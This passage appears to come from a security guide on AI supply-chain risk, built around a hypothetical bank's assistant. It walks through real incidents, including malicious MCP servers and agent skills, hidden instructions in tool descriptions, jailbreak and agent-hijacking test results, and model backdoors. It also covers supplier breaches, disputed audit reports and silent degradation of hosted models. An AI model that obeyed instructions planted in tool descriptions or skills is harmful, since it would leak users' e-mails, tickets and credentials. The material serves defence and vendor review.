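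Its foreword says that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of American models, and that Beijing wants lasting dependence on Chinese technology. It cites NIST's finding that a model from the Chinese company Zhipu was the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks, and warns that anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. It also describes attackers who used a DeepSeek model against South Korean banks. These are reasons to worry about trade, dependence and misuse, but they don't show that a company running such a model has a hidden trigger on its servers.

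In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones and found weaknesses in DeepSeek's. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often. These results concern weak safeguards and political bias, which a buyer can measure, and they may not apply to newer models.

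In a test that the security company CrowdStrike published in November 2025, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of ordinary cases and in about 27% when the prompt mentioned an industrial system in Tibet. This result is harder to classify. The place name acted a little like a trigger, but it made a common fault somewhat more common, whereas the planted backdoors in the experiments above typically switched on a behaviour that was otherwise almost absent. The flawed code is equally dangerous to its users whether or not anyone intended it, but CrowdStrike thought an accidental effect of political training was more likely than a deliberate plan. An accidental effect would be a natural backdoor in Reese and colleagues' sense.

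A developer's country is a poor substitute for tests like these. It doesn't show who wrote the training data, since anyone can post a comment that an American developer later collects. It can also be hard to establish, because companies adapt and rename models without disclosing their origin, as the House report warns. A ban would also treat different uses alike. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the report's finding that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. This doesn't require sending guests' questions to Alibaba, as using a service hosted by Alibaba would.

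The best argument for considering a publisher's country is that tests can miss backdoors. The House report warns that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect", which is true of any model. Khilar summarises mathematical proofs that, in some kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient test. Unlike a stranger whose comments end up in the training data, a publisher can do this to its own model. A clean test result is therefore less reassuring if a rival government can put pressure on the publisher.

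The blind spot matters most where one hidden action could do great damage, as in a military network or a power grid. Excluding a publisher from such systems is reasonable even without proof. The bank's assistant can't move money, and its ticket key opens only one customer's records, so a Chinese fallback model would be acceptable for the bank if it passed the same tests as any other model. Staff could ask it the same 200 questions twice, changing only the customer's name, nationality or address, and compare the answers. This would reveal a bias like the one CrowdStrike found, and might reveal a backdoor if one of those details were the trigger.

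## Third-party tool servers and agent skills

A language model can't send an e-mail or open a ticket itself, so the application runs tools for it. The application first gives the model a short description of each available tool, with its name, purpose and required inputs. The model then writes a request, such as "read ticket 4417", in a fixed format and receives the result as text.

A tool's maker supplies code, which runs with some of the user's rights, and text, which the model receives alongside the owner's instructions. This text can steer the model because instructions and data reach it in the same form. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) calls the tool interface an additional trust boundary because the model's plans become calls to outside systems, and the responses influence what the model does next.

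### MCP servers and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for these exchanges that lets one tool work with many AI applications. Anthropic introduced it as an open standard in November 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. It can be a service on its maker's computers or a package that users install on theirs.

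An agent skill is a folder with a file of written instructions and often some scripts. A skill for weekly reports might explain the layout and include a script that draws the charts. Anthropic added skills to its coding agent, Claude Code, in October 2025, and other companies' agents now support them. As *SkillProbe* (2026) explains, the agent loads a skill in stages so it doesn't have to keep the whole skill in its context. The scripts run on the user's computer with the user's full permissions. According to *MalSkillBench* (2026), a skill's description, instructions and scripts can all contain malicious content, and the description can make an agent choose the skill more often.

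### postmark-mcp: one added line

Postmark is a service that sends e-mail for other companies' applications. In September 2025 someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm so that AI assistants could send e-mail through Postmark. Postmark was not involved and had not yet published its own server on npm. The security company Koi found that the package's author had copied Postmark's code from GitHub and reused the name.

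Version 1.0.0 of the postmark-mcp package appeared on 15 September. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that sent a blind copy of every outgoing e-mail to an outsider. These dates come from Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Koi says the tool earned developers' trust over 15 harmless versions, but all of them came out within about two days.

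The code that Snyk published shows why a model could not have noticed the copy. The tool's description listed a recipient, a subject and a message as inputs, and its result confirmed that the e-mail had gone to that recipient, but neither mentioned the copy. A firewall that allows only approved destinations wouldn't have stopped the copies, because they left through Postmark's own service. They would have appeared in the sender's e-mail logs, which Snyk and Postmark told users to check.

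Koi's automated scanner flagged the package because its behaviour changed in version 1.0.16. The developer deleted the package without answering Koi's questions. Snyk found it gone on 25 September, so the malicious versions were available for about eight days at most. Copies already installed kept working and forwarding e-mails.

Koi guessed that 300 organisations were sending the outsider between 3,000 and 15,000 e-mails a day. It assumed that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a different organisation. ThaiCERT reports 1,643 downloads in total, and as with LiteLLM, the number of victims may be much smaller.

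The bank's one-week wait might have failed to block this package, because it would have ended on 24 September, possibly a day before the package disappeared. A minimum age of, say, three months for the package as a whole would have kept it out, as would checking whether Postmark's documentation mentioned it.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there, according to VPNCentral's *ClawHavoc Poisons OpenClaw ClawHub with 1,184 Malicious Skills*. Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on the site and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. It attributed 335 of these to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

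The ClawHavoc skills had professional-looking documentation that listed a fake helper program as a prerequisite. Anyone who followed the instructions installed malware that stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The skills themselves contained only written directions to the malware. The campaign targeted cryptocurrency owners with 111 skills that posed as cryptocurrency tools, and hurried users with 29 skills whose names were slight misspellings of ClawHub's own software. Among the other six malicious skills, two had a back door inside working search code, and a supposed weather tool sent the assistant's settings file, where users keep their keys, to an outsider.

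Secure Blink dates the first uploads to 27 January, and Antiy's *ClawHavoc* dates Koi's discovery to 1 February, about five days later. The audit began because a Koi researcher who used an OpenClaw assistant for his work wanted to know whether anyone vetted the skills it was installing, not because a victim had complained.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number had more than doubled, but the share had fallen to about 8%. Antiy counted 1,184 malicious packages from 12 accounts, and VPNCentral reports that one account published 677 of them. With a limit on uploads from new accounts, this campaign would have taken much more work.

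ClawHub first added a way for users to report skills. On 7 February, a date given in Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal*, it began sending every new skill to VirusTotal, which checks it for known malware. A language model also summarises what the skill does. ClawHub then approves the skill, adds a warning or blocks it, and repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw admitted that this was "not a silver bullet", since a skill can misdirect an agent in plain language without containing any malware. In May, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) found at least eight confirmed malicious skills still on the site. In June, ClawHub tightened its naming rules after 23 skills from outsiders appeared under official-looking names, according to DoNews' *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, a machine-written news item.

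### A tool that changes after approval

Developers who approved postmark-mcp on 16 September approved a harmless program. To guard against later changes, a company can pin a tool as it would a library, but it has to record the description as well as the code and refuse any change until someone approves it. The bank's application compares the ticketing tool's description with the approved text at every connection. Staff test this check by changing one word in a test copy. Re-approval works best if the reviewer sees only the differences. Snyk found one notable change between versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.18 of postmark-mcp, which a reviewer could easily miss when reading several hundred lines of code.

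Pinning fails if the tool depends on something outside the pinned files. The security company AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with a skill for Stitch, a Google design tool. The skill linked to a page on a domain that AIR controlled instead of including setup steps. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link at first led to Google's genuine documentation, and scanners from Cisco and Nvidia cleared the skill. Once many people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's e-mail address to AIR, but a malicious script could have read files. The skill's files didn't have to change, so their checksums would still have matched.

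*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the skill's submission and review on GitHub, but points out that AIR sells security products. The attack doesn't depend on the exact number. The bank can refuse skills that fetch instructions from the internet, or save a reviewed copy of the linked page and point the skill to that.

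Pinning is also weaker when the tool's maker runs the server. The bank can pin the description that the ticketing company sends, but the company can change the code behind it without changing the description. A hidden copy like the one in postmark-mcp would then leave no trace on the bank's side.

### A description that carries hidden instructions

Suppose the bank adds a currency converter whose description ends with an instruction to look up the customer's recent tickets and include them in each conversion request. The customer sees only the converted amount. The converter's code may contain nothing malicious, because the model uses the ticketing tool to retrieve the tickets and then sends them to the converter. The instruction could also take effect in conversations unrelated to currency, since the model receives every tool's description in every conversation.

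*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes skills in which attackers hid instructions in invisible characters or in comments that browsers don't display. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), based on 35,878 skills, also covers this kind of concealment.

As a control, a person reviews the text exactly as the model will receive it, with invisible characters made visible. The reviewer has to read every file in a skill, because the short description an agent loads first is only a small part of it. To test the process, staff can put a harmless invisible sentence in a sample description and see whether the reviewer finds it.

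A careful reader can still approve a malicious instruction if it looks ordinary. The ClawHavoc skills only had to ask users to install a helper program first, as legitimate manuals also do. Automated reviews don't reliably catch what people miss. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) describes a malicious skill that was still on the marketplace skills.sh in November and had passed three separate audits. Reviewing a tool's description also doesn't check its results, which are new each time, so for those the bank has to rely on limiting what the model can reach.

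### A tool with more access than its task needs

A skill normally has no permissions of its own. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, points out that a skill acts with the agent's authority, so a malicious one can use any account the agent is signed in to. The control is to give each tool its own credential, limited to its task, and to enforce that limit outside the model, as the bank does with its short-lived ticket key. A skill with scripts should run in an isolated environment that contains only the files and keys it needs.

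*Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) explains that the skill format has a field listing tools the agent may use without asking the user. The field looks like a permission list, but leaving a tool off it doesn't block that tool. Of 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 used the field, and 59% of those 770 skills understated what they could do. The format also has no term for access to passwords and keys.

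Narrow permissions don't prevent misuse of the access that a task requires. The postmark-mcp attack would have worked with a key that could only send e-mail. Tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. If the bank's assistant could read tickets and send e-mail, a hostile comment in a ticket might get it to mail the ticket's contents to a stranger, even though each tool had a properly limited key. The bank therefore has to review its tools as a set whenever it adds one.

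The bank could avoid some of this risk by having its own developers write the tool's description and the code that connects to the ticketing service. This is feasible because the assistant only reads and opens tickets. The text of the tickets would still come from outsiders.

### How common risky skills are

Pandey and colleagues scanned 6,309 skills from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp, between 28 July and 25 August 2026. They left out the most popular skills, which already attract scrutiny, and the ones nobody uses. A language model read every file in each skill and scored the skill separately for signs of malicious intent and for how much damage it could do. The researchers then ran all but three skills in a sandbox, and a different company's model assessed recordings of most of the runs.

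The scan labelled 338 skills (5.4%) malicious or suspicious. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly offered as hacking tools. Seven in ten of all the skills scanned had at least one consequential ability, half could run commands on the computer, and 13% could read passwords or keys. Four in five of the skills with the greatest potential for damage showed no sign of malicious intent. Many skills could also change without their authors' involvement, because 99% of those that relied on outside components left at least one unpinned.

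The 5.4% figure comes from a model's classifications, and three of the five researchers work for the company that built the scanner. The team read 140 randomly chosen "benign" skills in full and found no missed threats, which suggests that at most about 2% of the 5,971 skills labelled benign are threats. That could still be more than 100 skills. The researchers give no figure for false alarms. Running the skills added little to the search for malicious ones. Of the 336 skills that either method flagged as threats, both flagged only 11, partly because one short session exercises few of a skill's functions.

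In January, Liu and colleagues confirmed only 136 malicious skills out of 73,193 on skillsmp, or 0.2%, whereas Pandey and colleagues found signs of a threat in 6.6% of their sample from the same site. The methods explain much of the gap, though the marketplace may also have got worse in seven months. Liu and colleagues first discarded every skill that matched no suspicious pattern, then counted the rest only if they misbehaved in a sandbox and two reviewers agreed. Their figure is therefore closer to a minimum, while the 5.4% includes skills that a human reviewer might clear.

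The figures on access are more useful to a company choosing skills than either estimate of how many skills are malicious. If the bank's developers picked 20 skills at random from Pandey and colleagues' sample, about one would carry a threat label, but 14 would have at least one consequential ability. Staff could start by reviewing the skills that can both read credentials and contact the internet. In the sample, 397 of the 6,309 skills could do both, so the bank would probably have one or two to read closely.

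## Mercor, Mixpanel and Delve: suppliers' suppliers and the worth of audit reports

The bank can review a tool's description and limit the tool's key because the tool connects directly to the bank's system. It has far less control over its suppliers' suppliers. OpenAI, for example, bought training data from Mercor and web analytics from Mixpanel, and attackers breached both. Mercor used LiteLLM, the gateway that attackers compromised in March 2026. LiteLLM had obtained its security certifications through Delve, a start-up that a former client accused that month of faking audit reports. A bank that used OpenAI's models would have had a contract with OpenAI but probably not with any of the other four.

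### Mercor: training data and trade secrets

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The company confirmed a breach and called itself "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). It said outside investigators were at work, but it didn't answer questions about what the thieves had taken.

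The details come from people with an interest in the case. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors. If genuine, the samples show that the gang had some of Mercor's data, but not how much. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) gives a breakdown from court filings and the hackers' claims: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. On 1 April a plaintiff filed a class action alleging that Mercor's weak security had exposed more than 40,000 people.

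The AI developers also worried that Mercor's files could reveal how they select data and instruct the people who label it. Rivals would find these methods harder to copy than a dataset. Because Mercor worked for several competitors, a single theft could expose the methods of all of them. Nolan describes the reports that this happened as unconfirmed.

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to Wired's sources, and made no public statement. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it investigated whether the thieves had obtained its proprietary datasets. According to Benzinga's *Meta Halts Work With Mercor After Major Breach*, a spokesperson said the breach did not affect OpenAI's user data. Anthropic had not commented publicly by 4 April. Meta's pause kept new material away from Mercor, but neither company's response could recover anything already stolen.

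### Mixpanel: 17 days from discovery to notice

OpenAI used Mixpanel to track how people used the website where developers manage their access to its models. *OpenAI Confirms Data Exposure After Mixpanel Breach* (Jungco, 2025) traces the breach to a fraudulent text message. The attacker exported a dataset that included information about OpenAI's customers.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the dataset may have contained names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations, browsers and operating systems, referring websites, and user or organisation IDs. The dataset did not contain conversations, requests to the models, passwords, access keys or payment details. The incident would therefore not have affected the bank's customers, but it might have affected its developers, because a criminal who knew which employees managed the OpenAI account could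 send them a convincing fake warning about an expiring key.

Mixpanel became aware of the attack on 9 November 2025 and, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), told OpenAI soon afterwards that it was investigating. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November and published its notice the next day, while it was still contacting those affected. Customers learned of the breach 17 days after Mixpanel did, and for 16 of those days OpenAI didn't have the data that showed whom to contact.

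OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its live services, stopped using the company and began wider security reviews of its other suppliers. On 19 December it corrected its public notice, which had mentioned only users of its developer service. Some ChatGPT users who had filed help requests or logged in to the developer site were also affected. OpenAI said it had notified them at the same time as the other affected users.

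Mixpanel could have counted visits using a random number for each visitor instead of a name. That would have served most of the same purposes, as the counts and topic labels do for the bank's analytics firm. CX Today's *OpenAI Discloses Mixpanel Hack, Highlighting Risks in Third-Party Data Security* quotes Ron Zayas, a privacy executive who advises companies to strip customer data before sharing it.

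### How buyers check a supplier

A customer usually can't inspect a supplier's computers, so it relies on documents that the supplier provides.

| Document | What it covers | Who pays and who checks | What it leaves out about models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The supplier's answers about passwords, backups, staff training and so on | The supplier answers at its own expense; often nobody checks | Anything the buyer didn't ask, such as whether the supplier trains on prompts |
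| SOC 2 Type I report | Whether the supplier had suitable controls on a given date | The supplier pays an accounting firm | Whether the model is the one advertised, or has a backdoor |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Whether the controls also worked over a period, often 3 to 12 months | The supplier pays an accounting firm | The same, and whether the model's answers got worse |
| ISO 27001 certificate | Whether the supplier has a working system for managing security risks | The supplier pays a certification body | How any model behaves |
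| ISO 42001 certificate | Whether the supplier has a working system for managing AI risks | The supplier pays a certification body | Test results for a particular model |
| Penetration-test summary | What hired testers could break into within agreed limits | The supplier pays a security firm | Prompt injection and poisoned data, unless the agreed limits include them |
| List of sub-suppliers | Companies that handle customers' personal data for the supplier | The supplier writes it | Most data contractors and open-source libraries |

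SOC 2 is a standard from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* lists five areas in which an auditor may examine controls: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. None of these requires the auditor to test a model for hidden behaviour. An auditor could correctly conclude that two employees approve every new set of weights, even if the weights they approved contain a backdoor. ISO 42001 deals with AI directly, but it certifies how a company manages its AI work, so a company with a good process for assessing AI risks can still release a model that obeys commands hidden in a document.

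A list of sub-suppliers should have included Mixpanel, which received names and e-mail addresses. A list from Mercor probably wouldn't have included LiteLLM, because Mercor ran the library itself and the LiteLLM project didn't normally receive Mercor's data. A buyer that wants to know about such libraries also has to ask for a bill of materials.

The supplier pays for nearly all of this evidence, and an auditor who finds many faults may lose the client to a more lenient one. Buyers rarely see the price, which can suggest how much work was done. Delve's accuser says the company first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 report, then dropped the price to $6,000 and added ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had gone to the penetration test, it would have covered only $30 an hour.

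### Delve: what the accuser alleges

Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for security audits. In late December 2025, hundreds of its clients received an anonymous e-mail claiming that their audit reports were fraudulent and that a public spreadsheet had exposed them. In March 2026, a former client published *Delve*, an analysis of the leaked files, under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026). It alleges that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that cooperative audit firms signed them.

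The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. The same awkwardly worded sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, in the section meant to describe the individual company. DeepDelver also compared test results in the 259 Type II reports. All of them stated that the auditor couldn't test the company's response to security incidents because there had been none, and the same word was missing from that sentence each time. They also all recorded no significant change in key staff. Some drafts contained an auditor's conclusion but still had blanks where the client was supposed to describe its business.

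Delve denied the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, which TechInformed dates to 20 March, the company said that it doesn't issue audit reports, that independent licensed auditors test the controls and write the final opinions, and that shared wording is normal because clients adopt standard controls. Four days later, Delve offered its clients free repeat audits and penetration tests. In a later statement, chief executive Karun Kaushik apologised for the inconvenience to customers and conceded that Delve "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, he also said that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and had stopped all automation that touched the audit process. He still called the posts a smear campaign and accused an attacker of buying Delve's service under false pretences to steal its data.

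Standard controls could explain much of the shared wording, but not the identical test results. If 90% of companies go three months without a significant change in key staff, the chance that all 259 would do so is about one in 700 billion. Even at 99%, the chance would be only 7%. How the accuser obtained the files doesn't affect this evidence, provided they are genuine. Kaushik's complaint about stolen data suggests that at least some are.

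Delve's best defence is that both sides call the files drafts, so an auditor might have done real tests later and corrected the text. But by Delve's own account, auditors do their tests after the draft is written, so any test results in a draft can't have come from those tests. Establishing whether anyone later did the tests would require comparing the final signed reports with the auditors' working papers, because the leaked drafts alone can't show it.

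In response to the accusation, which was still unproven, Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). One of Delve's founders called this "parting ways". Accorp, an audit firm that DeepDelver links to many of the reports, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

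The AICPA has since issued guidance for the accountants who review other firms' work. It classes SOC 2 audits with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures as "nonconforming", meaning that they don't meet professional standards. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) doesn't name Delve, so the guidance isn't a finding against the company, but the reports would fail this standard if DeepDelver's account is accurate.

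### What a genuine audit would have changed at LiteLLM

LiteLLM had hired Delve for two security certifications, according to DigitalToday, and it advertised both SOC 2 Type II and ISO 27001 to business customers. DeepDelver's analysis doesn't establish that LiteLLM's own reports were false. After the March attack, LiteLLM switched to Delve's competitor Vanta, and Dholakia's *LiteLLM + Vanta* announced that LiteLLM would also look for independent auditors. LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced the new report, which was out before attackers took over the project's release system in October.

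A customer who had insisted on a properly audited report would therefore still have been exposed to the October attack. The company under audit usually supplies the list of controls, and the auditor tests what is on it. If the list doesn't mention pinning the versions of build tools, the auditor may never look at the unpinned scanner that let the March attackers in.

Auditors also work from samples. Suppose a company had to revoke 40 leaked keys during the audit period and missed one. An auditor who checked 10 of the 40 at random would have a one-in-four chance of finding the key that still worked.

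Audits are still reasonably good at showing whether a company does routine things consistently, such as closing the accounts of people who leave. A buyer should treat a good report as evidence about those routines, but should also limit what the supplier's software can reach.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

Suppose the bank's analytics firm sends its SOC 2 Type II report. The report opens with the auditor's opinion and a signed statement from the firm's management. It then describes the system and lists the controls in a long table, with the auditor's tests and results. Many buyers only check that the report exists. DeepDelver found that quite a few large companies never opened the reports they received.

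The bank should start with the report's scope. The system description may cover the dashboard where the bank reads its statistics but leave out the servers that receive its nightly export. The report would then provide little evidence about the bank's data. It may also cover only security, although the bank also needs confidentiality.

The next thing to check is the period the report covers. If it ran from January to March 2026 and the bank reads the report in December, the evidence is more than eight months old. Suppliers often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed. The supplier writes this letter and no auditor checks it.

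In the table of tests, an exception is a case where a control didn't work. For example, the auditor might have checked 25 former employees and found that two still had working accounts. The bank should ask whether anyone used those accounts and what the firm changed, but it has no reason to reject the firm over this. If the exceptions are serious, the auditor may give a "qualified" opinion, meaning the controls were adequate except in the areas named.

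A table with no exceptions needs careful reading too. The bank should count the controls that the auditor couldn't test because nothing triggered them, since those controls haven't been shown to work. It should also check whether the auditor "inquired", which means asked someone, or "inspected", which means looked at a record. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* warns that a rushed audit may rely too heavily on asking.

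Many reports leave out sub-suppliers, an approach auditors call the carve-out method. The analytics firm's auditor might assume, without testing, that the firm's cloud host protects its buildings and encrypts its disks, so the bank also needs the host's own report. Both reports might omit the contractor whose employee fell for the phishing e-mail in the bank's threat model. Reports also list tasks that the auditor assumes customers perform, such as removing former employees' access to the dashboard, and the bank has to check that it performs them.

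Finally, the bank should find out who signed the report. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue one. The bank can look the firm up in the public register of its US state, use the contact details there to confirm that it issued the report, and ask for the results of its last peer review. The AICPA suggests that peer reviewers compare about five of a firm's SOC 2 audits when they suspect a problem. If two of the bank's suppliers use the same auditor, the bank can compare their reports and look for matching test results, which would be abnormal. Matching descriptions of controls are to be expected.

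Questionnaires need a similar check. DeepDelver admits that Delve's software used the company's written policies to answer about 70% of one buyer's questionnaire, so the answers included false statements that a penetration test and backup exercises had taken place. The company didn't correct them. Problems arose only when buyers asked to see the penetration-test report and the latest risk assessment, and the company lost several deals as a result. Asking for the evidence behind three or four important answers may therefore reveal more than asking another hundred questions.

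### Contract terms that reach sub-suppliers

The bank can't contract with every company in the chain, but its contracts with direct suppliers can require them to pass certain duties on to their own suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes some of these terms compulsory for EU banks. The table shows how much each term would have helped the direct customers in the three cases: the AI developers that used Mercor, OpenAI as Mixpanel's customer, and companies that relied on LiteLLM's certifications from Delve.

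| Contract term | Mercor | Mixpanel | Delve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before a sub-supplier changes | Little help, since LiteLLM was a library that Mercor ran itself | No help, since OpenAI chose Mixpanel | Some help, if it also covers the auditor and the compliance firm |
| Deadline for reporting a breach | Would speed up the response, but not prevent the theft | Large help, if it also covers delivery of the affected data | Little help, since false assurance isn't a data breach |
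| Limits on data use and retention | Large help, since there would be less to steal | Large help, since visits can be counted without names | No help with a false report |
| Right to audit | Some help, if someone examines how Mercor installs libraries | Little help against one successful phishing message | Large help, since the customer can ask for the evidence behind the report |
| Deletion on exit | Helps only former customers | Protects against a second breach, but not this one | No help with a false report |

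The contract should set one deadline for the first warning and another for a list of the people affected. Under a single 72-hour limit, Mixpanel could have sent its first warning on time and still taken 16 days to hand over the data. If the contract had required the data within five days, and OpenAI had again needed one more day, customers would have known on 15 November instead of 26 November.

Deadlines also add up along the chain. If the analytics firm's contractor has 72 hours to tell the firm, and the firm has another 72 to tell the bank, the bank may not hear until the sixth day even if both meet their deadlines. The bank can ask for 24 hours at each step, but the clock still starts only when someone notices the breach, and the bank judged in its own ranking that the loss of the logs might never be discovered.

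Limits on data are the most useful of these terms because they work even if the supplier's security fails and nobody notices. For Mercor's customers, such a clause could require separate storage for each project, code names instead of product names, and deletion once a project ends. One drawback is that specialists who know less about a project may produce less useful examples. The clause should also specify whether the supplier may train models on the data, since a breach notice wouldn't cover that use.

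A right to audit is less useful to a small customer than it seems, because large providers often offer their SOC 2 report instead of an inspection, and that report is the document the customer wanted to check. The bank could instead ask for the right to question the auditor and see samples of evidence. In March, Delve began offering formal engagement letters from auditors, which clients could show to their own customers. Such a letter proves that a company hired an auditor, but not that the auditor did the work.

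Compliance firms also belong on the list of sub-suppliers, because they hold sensitive material. According to DeepDelver, the leaked drafts contained signatures and diagrams of clients' systems. DeepDelver also reproduces an e-mail to clients in which Kaushik blamed human error for making the spreadsheet public. A diagram of the servers that hold a gateway's keys would help the kind of attacker who targeted LiteLLM, so a supplier should share it with its auditor only through a system that the supplier controls.

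Deletion on exit is the hardest promise to check. When the bank leaves the analytics firm, it can ask for written confirmation that the firm and its contractors have deleted the data, and for the date by which the backups will be deleted. Before leaving, staff can add a made-up topic label to the nightly export, and after the deletion date they can ask the firm to search for it while they watch. Finding the label would show that the firm hasn't deleted everything, but a contractor may still have a copy even if the search finds nothing.

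## When a hosted model changes without notice

When a hosted model gets worse, the bank's application doesn't raise an error, so the fall in quality can last for weeks before anyone is sure of it. An outage, by comparison, is obvious within minutes. An auditor's report can't show whether the model still answers as well as it did last month.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

In August and September 2025, three faults lowered the quality of some answers from Anthropic's Claude models while the service stayed up. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the faults to infrastructure bugs and states that the company never reduces quality because of demand or server load.

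| Fault | Cause | Share of requests | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | A routing error sent requests to servers set up for much longer texts | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | 5 August to 4 September |
| Stray characters | A faulty setting sometimes made very unlikely tokens probable | Not published; three models | 25 August to 2 September |
| Lost tokens | New code exposed a compiler bug that could discard the most probable token | Not published; Claude Haiku 3.5 and possibly two others | Late August to 4 September, or 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

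The routing error became much worse on 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. Once a user had reached a wrong server, their next message was likely to go there too. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted, so the overall share of misrouted requests understates the share of users affected. Customers who bought the same model through Amazon were less affected, with misrouting peaking at 0.18% of requests.

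The stray characters were easy to recognise, since an English answer might contain a word of Thai. The compiler bug was much harder to diagnose. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug had stayed hidden until engineers removed a December 2024 workaround.

Anthropic's tests missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still pass a benchmark. The scores were also noisy, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, which made the complaints look random. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on its live systems, where a routing error can show up.

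Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing error began, it posted a public notice about Sonnet 4 and described the affected requests as "a small percentage" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Anthropic status*). It closed the incident on 17 September, when it published the full explanation (Anthropic, 2025, *Model output quality*).

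### Quality problems in 2026

Claude Code's quality dropped again the following spring, this time because of deliberate product changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. On 26 March it tried to clear old reasoning from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug kept clearing it on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, and a later test found that this reduced performance by 3%.

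The changes did not affect the models' API, so an assistant like the bank's would have worked normally while the bank's programmers got worse help. Anthropic's reviews and automated tests again missed the problems at first. The idle-session bug appeared only in a situation that few tests recreate, and the first evaluations of the new instruction showed no decline. Anthropic had undone all three changes by 20 April and explained them on 23 April.

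LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need a signal during an incident, not just an explanation weeks later. This criticism is fair for the bug but less fair for the lower reasoning default, which Anthropic announced in the product when it made the change.

An early warning may contain little detail, however. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected parts of its API and said only that the company was investigating a potential issue. Customers could not tell from this first notice whether answers had become worse or only slower.

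### Testing hosts of the same open-weight model

Companies that host the same open-weight model may not give equivalent answers, although customers tend to assume they will. A host can save money through quantisation, which stores the weights with less numerical precision, or it can set up the software incorrectly. Because the weights are public, an outsider can run them and compare the results with the host's.

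*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this comparison into a statistical test. In the basic version, the tester sends 25 prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects about ten answers per prompt from each. Repeated answers are needed because answers vary at random even when both copies are the same model.

The test then measures how similar the answers to the same prompt are. It lines up two answers and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. It does this for pairs from the trusted copy, pairs from the host and mixed pairs, and combines the averages:

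$$D = S_{\text{copy}} + S_{\text{host}} - 2\,S_{\text{mixed}}$$

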